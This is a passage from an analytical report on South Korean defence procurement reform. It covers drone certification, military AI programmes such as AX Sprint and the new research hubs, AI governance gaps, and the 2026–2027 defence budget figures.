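Certification would be more useful for products that are already on sale. The ministry's model is Blue UAS, the Pentagon's list of commercial drones that have passed its security checks, so that each American unit does not have to vet them again. In the Korean version, the Defense Drone Agency would support testing and certification, and DAPA would buy from the approved products.

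The government's 4 June strategy also includes certification for public buyers in general. It refers to both Blue UAS and Green UAS, a similar American scheme for non-military buyers, and would be based on a Korean standard for modular parts that work across different drones. It is unclear how the military and government-wide schemes would fit together. A manufacturer with annual sales of 170 million won could hardly afford two sets of tests.

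Hwang said in August that the drone industry still lacked a clearly established certification and testing system. To build one, someone will have to write the standards, equip test sites and decide how often to recheck a model.

The hardest decision may be about Chinese parts. If the ministry bans them all, very few Korean drones are likely to qualify. If it allows Chinese motors, as the Pentagon has for most of the drones it has cleared, the list could still protect military data but wouldn't protect supplies in a crisis. The ministry could start by banning only the Chinese parts that store or transmit data and tighten the rules as Korean suppliers grow, but that would fall short of Ahn's promise of 100 per cent domestic components.

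In November 2026, without waiting for the new law, the government took the smaller step of designating its first "innovative products" for defence, including a mobile drone station and a combat uniform that doesn't melt in intense heat (박, 2026, *정부, 국방분야 최초 혁신제품 지정*). The designation is meant to widen military use of civilian technology.

### AI chips and robots

The most prominent item in DAPA's August briefing was a nuclear-powered submarine, for which the agency promised a project plan by the end of 2026. It also promised to promote AI chips, and drones and robots that use "physical AI" (AI that controls machines in the real world). These tasks are part of the wider role that DAPA declared at its twentieth anniversary, that of a strategic agency managing national security assets, according to 이데일리's *개청 20돌 방사청, '무기 획득' 넘어 국가안보 자산 통합 사업화* (2026).

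Chips matter to drones because an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. A drone that can analyse its camera images on board may still finish its mission without that link, but the chip has to be light and use little power. In April 2026, the National Assembly's defence committee approved a Defense Semiconductor Support Act, one of 19 bills listed in the Ministry of National Defense's *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026). Developing a military chip usually takes years, so the first drones in the 20,000-drone order will probably use existing processors.

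DAPA also plans a database of weapons suppliers and an early warning system for shortages, which could show how much each drone depends on Chinese parts. Commissioner Lee Yong-chul said 2026 would be the first year of a new structure for the defence industry. He has been nominated as justice minister, so a successor will probably have to carry out most of the programme.

### One small drone under both procedures

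The table shows how the Army would buy a small reconnaissance drone that a Korean company already sells, first under the ordinary procedure and then under the one that officials have proposed.

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Proposed procedure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | None | The company has its drone tested against military standards | Not yet law |
| Request | The Army asks for a drone with set performance figures | The Army describes a mission or a range of performance | DAPA's plan for joint purchases from 2027 |
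| Check for overlap | The Defense Drone Agency compares the request with those of other services | No change | In force since November 2026 |
| Requirement | The Joint Chiefs decide, with prior research and verification as part of the same process | The Joint Chiefs still decide | In force since July 2026 |
| Money | The drone needs a place in the medium-term plan and the yearly budget | No change announced | In force |
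| Testing | The military tests the drone and the minister judges the result | Certification replaces much of the testing, and the Army inspects the drones on delivery | Not yet law |
| Purchase | DAPA invites proposals and signs a contract | DAPA chooses among certified drones and signs a contract | DAPA's role is in force, but the shortcut is not yet law |
| Upgrade | A major change goes back to the Joint Chiefs | The company keeps improving the drone from soldiers' feedback | Not yet law |

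The one major time-saver already in force is the merged review, which should also remove duplicate checks, according to the defence ministry's May notice.

The proposals would save time mainly in testing and upgrades, and would do much less to reduce budget delays. A drone may change within weeks, but the Assembly approves money once a year, so a product that misses one budget may have to wait for the next. The ministry could avoid some of this delay by budgeting for a type of drone, such as short-range reconnaissance, and choosing the model later.

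### Would faster buying produce cheaper drones?

Shin Jong-woo, who questioned the military's grasp of drone warfare, also doubts that its buying habits can support the new approach. He told Bahk that procurement "takes far too long" while North Korea races to acquire drones, and that "we keep trying to equip drones with expensive systems".

The ministry largely agrees about the delays. An official quoted in the same article, though not replying directly to Shin, called the slow fielding of drones and AI "a serious problem". The official blamed procedures that the procurement law requires and said expendable drones needed a different approach.

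That answers only half of Shin's criticism. A new law could remove steps, but it couldn't stop a service from asking for a better camera, a longer range and a more secure radio on a drone it expects to lose. Each request may be reasonable, but together they can make the drone too expensive to use in large numbers. Domestic parts and military certification could also raise the price. Once the ministry publishes the simplified requirements for K-LUCAS, they will be an early test of whether the Joint Chiefs accept plainer equipment.

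To speed up buying, DAPA's joint-purchase plan would replace formal testing of drones with an inspection by the buyer. An inspection can show that a drone flies and matches its description, but it may not reveal how the drone behaves in winter, under jamming or after a month of rough handling. This is often an acceptable risk for a cheap reconnaissance drone, because a drone that fails one time in ten can still be better value than a perfect one at twice the price, and soldiers will find many of its faults quickly. But a drone with a warhead could kill the people launching it, and a counter-drone weapon might hit a friendly aircraft, so both need thorough safety tests however urgently the forces want them.

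Frequent upgrades also complicate security. Certification applies only to the version testers examined, and a software update a month later could introduce a flaw or a new connection to a foreign server. If every update needed full certification, the military would lose the speed it wanted. A reasonable compromise would be to recheck the radio, flight controller and data handling whenever they change, and let the company change less sensitive parts freely.

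Accountability may be harder to preserve. The ordinary procedure produces written performance figures and a formal test result, which auditors can use to work out whether the requirement, the product or the contract was at fault. When the mission is broad and the drone changes every few months, a company can argue that it delivered what the buyer asked for at the time. DAPA could reduce this risk by recording which version it accepted, what the soldiers reported and who approved each change. This would add some of the paperwork that the new process is meant to reduce, but far less than another full review would.

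## Defence AI programmes and the budgets for 2026 and 2027

South Korea's acquisition system suits software even less than it suits drones. In February 2026 the presidential National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry published *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), a national AI action plan with 99 tasks in 12 fields, including defence. The plan said that weapons take 10 to 20 years to acquire while AI technology changes every 6 to 12 months, and that the military had no acquisition procedure designed for software.

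### The action plan and the new assistant minister

The defence part of the plan has seven tasks. The defence ministry is responsible for most of them, while DAPA handles the rules on buying AI and helps arms companies use it.

The ministry's largest technical task is to build a military foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many jobs, by the end of 2027. Developers will start with a Korean civilian model and need military data to adapt it, but the armed forces classify most of their data, and even arms manufacturers have limited access. The ministry is therefore due to sort its data by security level, catalogue it and set up a secure cloud area where companies can develop and test software. Only Korean organisations would have access. The ministry aims to have working AI systems for non-combat tasks by the end of 2029 and for combat by the end of 2030.

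AI in weapons and AI in support systems, such as logistics software, now follow separate rules, and DAPA has to design one acquisition procedure for both. By 2030, the military should be able to update the AI in weapons at least every six months and in support systems every three months. It could hardly do this if every important upgrade went back to the Joint Chiefs, so the target depends on much the same legal changes as faster drone purchases. DAPA is also due to finish new contract rules for AI by the end of 2026 and try them in research programmes from the second quarter of 2027.

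The ministry's new assistant minister for AI and advanced technology is meant to advocate for this work at a senior level. Under the ministry's draft decree, the assistant minister would replace the director-general for force policy on the acquisition committee. The ministry would gain no extra vote, so the new official could raise questions about software early but couldn't decide them alone. A public consultation in January 2026 drew no significant comments.

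The action plan also calls for a chief AI officer at the ministry, with authority over both weapons and support systems, and for a defence AI committee that can stop duplicate projects. The assistant minister is an obvious candidate for chief AI officer.

### AX Sprint and the research hubs

The Ministry of National Defense calls its programme for bringing AI into the armed forces "defence AX", short for AI transformation. According to its *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), Ahn reviewed the programme's progress with about 30 officials in November 2025. The ministry's early aims were modest, such as using AI to simplify administration. In the longer term, it wants "AI policy staff" to support the minister and "AI combat staff" to assist commanders, apparently software that would do some of staff officers' work.

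AX Sprint is the part of the programme that adapts civilian AI products for military use. The ministry runs it and had chosen companies for 20 projects by August 2026, according to *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* (Kim, 2026). The government will spend 40 billion won on the projects by 2027. They include software that turns drone footage into three-dimensional maps, forecasts weather for operations, predicts how long equipment will last and checks code for security flaws. Most of the projects support soldiers or administrators and don't control weapons.

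The best-known project is a military smartphone that can control drones from different makers. Each type of drone now needs its own control equipment. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, an IT services company, is developing software to replace it. When a soldier tells a drone to fly to a point on the map, the software will have to convert the instruction into commands that model accepts, then display the drone's video and position data in a common format. The AI runs on the phone itself, so it should depend less on a connection to a distant server. The phone would also interpret between Korean and American troops during joint operations.

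A single controller would help the plan for 500,000 drone warriors, because recruits could learn one set of controls. It wouldn't solve the shortage of instructors for first-person-view flying, which takes practice with any controller. The project depends on manufacturers sharing details of their control software or adopting a common standard, which the Defense Drone Agency could encourage.

Security is a harder problem, because a flaw in the phone could expose several types of drone at once. Kim reports that such worries have made the South Korean military slow to adopt smartphones, although Samsung has supplied tactical phones to the US Army since 2018. The Korean version will have its own security management system.

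The ministry also runs the five planned research hubs. Defence Minister Kang opened the first on 12 October 2026 at Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). The action plan's deadline had been the end of June. Ajou University is the ministry's partner at Pangyo. Researchers there will collect data from physical operations and use it to train humanoid and many-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and detect dangerous chemicals.

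The hub at Yongsan in central Seoul will use classified data to develop AI for command and control. Researchers in Daejeon, with support from the science university KAIST, will work on agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The Busan hub will cover maritime logistics, and the one at Yangjae in southern Seoul will work on automated target recognition for the Air Force.

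DAPA runs neither AX Sprint nor the hubs, so the ministry can start trials without waiting for a full weapons programme. But as with the rapid pilot projects, a successful trial may not lead to an order. Forty billion won can pay for 20 sets of prototypes and trials, but is unlikely to buy a new phone for every squad.

### Rules for military AI

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 exempts AI that developers and users intend solely for defence or national security, and leaves the definition of qualifying systems to a presidential decree. This limit matters for AX Sprint, whose projects start from civilian products. The act could cover a translation model that a company also sells to the public but exempt a version built only for soldiers.

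The action plan called for the ministry to introduce a separate defence AI bill by mid-2026. The bill is mainly meant to provide a legal basis for the ministry's AI programme and the offices that manage it. The ministry is also due to standardise how the forces collect, share and check data, and to set up a process for evaluating and certifying AI models.

None of the seven defence tasks requires a person to approve an attack. A passage on training officers describes combat systems that operate with minimal human intervention as becoming a reality. The document treats the safety of military AI largely as a matter of security and reliability. The risks it covers include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions change how a model behaves.

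The ministry is due to hold regular exercises from late 2026 in which testers attack its AI systems, and to introduce a way of assessing their security and reliability by the end of 2027. The foundation model should also have a rollback function that lets operators return to an earlier version after an error. These measures make it more likely that an AI system will do what a commander intends, but they don't settle which decisions a commander may leave to it. The target recognition work at Yangjae will make that question more pressing, because the same software could highlight a vehicle for a pilot to check or select it as a target without human approval.

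International humanitarian law applies to South Korea's forces whatever domestic rules the ministry adopts. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, South Korea has favoured building on that law. In 2023 it joined the United States, Japan, Australia and others in proposing draft articles that would base prohibitions and other limits on existing law rather than ban all autonomous weapons. Under the action plan, the foreign ministry is to take an active part in the UN and in REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, but the plan sets no more specific position on autonomous weapons.

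### The 2026 budget and its two totals

The defence budget for 2026 was 65.9 trillion won, including 20.0 trillion for force improvement, according to the Ministry of National Defense. The total was 7.5 per cent higher than in 2025. AI and manned-unmanned systems received 496.8 billion won. Drones and counter-drone defences received about 679 billion, calculated from the published 2027 figure and its growth rate. Together, the two categories made up less than 2 per cent of the budget, even if no project was counted in both.

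Reports on the 2027 budget give a higher total for 2026, 67.7 trillion won. From 2027 the government counts defence spending as "total expenditure" on running costs, force improvement and the administration of conscription, according to 이 (2026), in *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정*. Officials recalculated the 2026 total in the same way so that the two years could be compared.

Conscription administration, which cost about 518 billion won in 2026, accounts for only part of the 1.84 trillion won difference between the two totals. Almost all the rest is in running costs, which are 45.9 trillion won under the old count and 47.2 trillion under the new one. The extra money probably comes from special accounts and funds outside the general budget, which a total expenditure figure normally includes.

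Measured on the same basis in both years, the defence budget grows by 7.3 per cent in 2027. Comparing the 2027 budget with the old 2026 total gives 10.3 per cent because the method of counting changed. The change also helped the government to announce its first defence budget above 70 trillion won. If spending under the old count also grew by 7.3 per cent, it would have reached about 70.7 trillion won, so the budget would probably have narrowly passed that mark anyway.

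### What changed between September and December

The cabinet adopted a draft 2027 defence budget of 73.3 trillion won on 1 September 2026, according to 최 (2026), in *[2027년 예산안] 국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영*. The National Assembly passed a budget of 72.7 trillion won on 2 December (72.6559 trillion before rounding, which some reports truncate to 72.6 trillion). All figures in the table use the new counting method.

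| Billion won | 2026 | 2027 draft | 2027 final | Growth, 2026 to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total defence budget | 67,704.0 | 73,277.7 | 72,655.9 | 7.3% |
| Force improvement | 19,954.4 | 22,711.2 | 22,286.4 | 11.7% |
| Running costs | 47,231.8 | 50,041.6 | 49,844.6 | 5.5% |
| AI and manned-unmanned systems | 496.8 | 772.7 | 721.3 | 45.2% |
| Drones and counter-drone systems | about 679 | about 810 | 774.6 | 14.1% |

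The draft figure for AI and manned-unmanned systems comes from MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026). The draft figure for drones is an estimate based on the rise of almost 20 per cent that Arthur reported in September in *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels* (2026).

The Assembly cut 814.4 billion won from the draft and added 192.6 billion elsewhere, a net reduction of 621.8 billion. The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026) attributes this mainly to the stronger won. The draft assumed an exchange rate of 1,490 won to the dollar, and lawmakers lowered this to 1,360, which saved 468.9 billion won on foreign purchases without reducing what the forces could buy. The other cuts came to about 345 billion won.

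Funding for AI and manned-unmanned systems fell by 51.4 billion won between the draft and the final budget. Neither the ministry nor the press has broken down the reduction, so it is unclear how much came from the exchange rate and how much from smaller programmes.

In September the government also announced an increase in the budget for manned-unmanned systems from 0.8 to 1.2 trillion won. This broader category covers AI, robots and drones, and seems to include border surveillance equipment and 169.9 billion won for robots that find and remove explosives. No updated total for this category appeared with the final budget. The final 721.3 billion won covers only the narrower category in the table, so it is not evidence that the Assembly cut the 1.2 trillion by 40 per cent.

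Lawmakers did increase funding for a few projects. They added 15 billion won for research on drone swarms, according to *국방예산 첫 70조 돌파…전작권·자주국방 예산 32% 증액* (전, 2026). The final budget for that research is 15.1 billion won, so the government's draft apparently included almost nothing for it, although the ministry had presented drone swarms in June as a next-generation capability. The Assembly also added 10 billion won for a medium-altitude reconnaissance drone.

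The final budget has 67.3 billion won for training drone warriors, about twice the 33 billion of 2026. The ministry needs to buy about 16,000 training drones, less than 50% more than the previous 11,000, which should leave more money for instructors and facilities if prices hold steady. The budget also funds small attack drones for squads and the Korean list of approved drones. A new 28.5-billion-won programme will test AI-controlled machines in transport, guarding bases and handling dangerous materials, jobs that now occupy many soldiers. The ministry will also spend 56.5 billion won on developing military chips.

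Despite a large increase of 45 per cent, AI spending is still far below spending on crewed aircraft. The September draft budget allocated 3.3 trillion won to KF-21 fighter production, more than four times the final sum for all drones and counter-drone systems.

### Korean robots and imported munitions

Total budgets are rising, but particular programmes face severe cuts. DAPA gave Yoo Yong-won, an opposition lawmaker on the Assembly's defence committee, its budget requests for four uncrewed systems and the amounts for them in the government's 2027 draft budget. Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026) published the figures in September.

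| Programme | Requested (billion won) | Granted in the draft (billion won) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arion-SMET uncrewed ground vehicle | 8.8 | 0.35 | 4% |
| Imported medium-range loitering munitions | 40.3 | 38.4 | 95% |
| Coastal surveillance drones | 43.4 | 0.24 | 0.6% |
| Rifle-firing drones | 10.3 | 4.3 | 42% |

Korean companies make the Arion-SMET and have bid for both types of drone. Together these three programmes received about 4.9 billion won, or 8 per cent of the 62.5 billion that DAPA requested. The contrast with the imported munitions is awkward for a government that promises to build up domestic drone makers. But the shortfall reflects a disagreement within the government and doesn't show that DAPA prefers foreign products.

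Yoo called uncrewed systems an urgent matter of life and death for soldiers and said "the government's response remains slow". Financial News contrasted the cuts with the ministry's promise of 500,000 drone warriors. The comparison is a fair criticism of priorities, although a cut to a weapons programme doesn't automatically free money for training.

The same article also gives a less damning explanation, that some systems had failed performance requirements and their programmes were late. This appears to refer to the two types of drone. If no product has passed its tests, DAPA can't sign a purchase contract, and money in the 2027 budget would go unspent. That could justify even the 99 per cent cut to coastal surveillance drones. It would help to know which requirements the drones failed, because a drone that narrowly misses an ambitious range target might still be worth buying, while one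 that can't stay airborne in a sea wind needs more work.

That explanation doesn't fit the Arion-SMET well. The vehicle, made by Hanwha Aerospace, won the Army's competition for a multipurpose uncrewed vehicle in July 2026. DAPA signed a production contract on 4 September, three days after the cabinet adopted the draft budget, so the programme is going ahead. But its first phase has a total budget of 49.6 billion won, and 0.35 billion won is less than 1 per cent of that, so most of the money would have to come from other years. The late selection may have persuaded budget officials that DAPA couldn't spend much in 2027. A delay would matter to Hanwha because the Army is planning a follow-up project worth 500 billion won.

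The Assembly could have reversed these cuts in December, but published accounts of its changes mention none of the four programmes. Lawmakers added 192.6 billion won across the defence budget, of which about 155 billion went to other items, chiefly moving aircraft and equipment out of Gwangju air base and compensating people who live with military noise. The remaining amount, about 37 billion, was too little to restore all the Korean programmes in full, which would have taken 57.6 billion. It could have covered the 8.45 billion missing from the Arion-SMET request, but not the shortfall for coastal surveillance drones.
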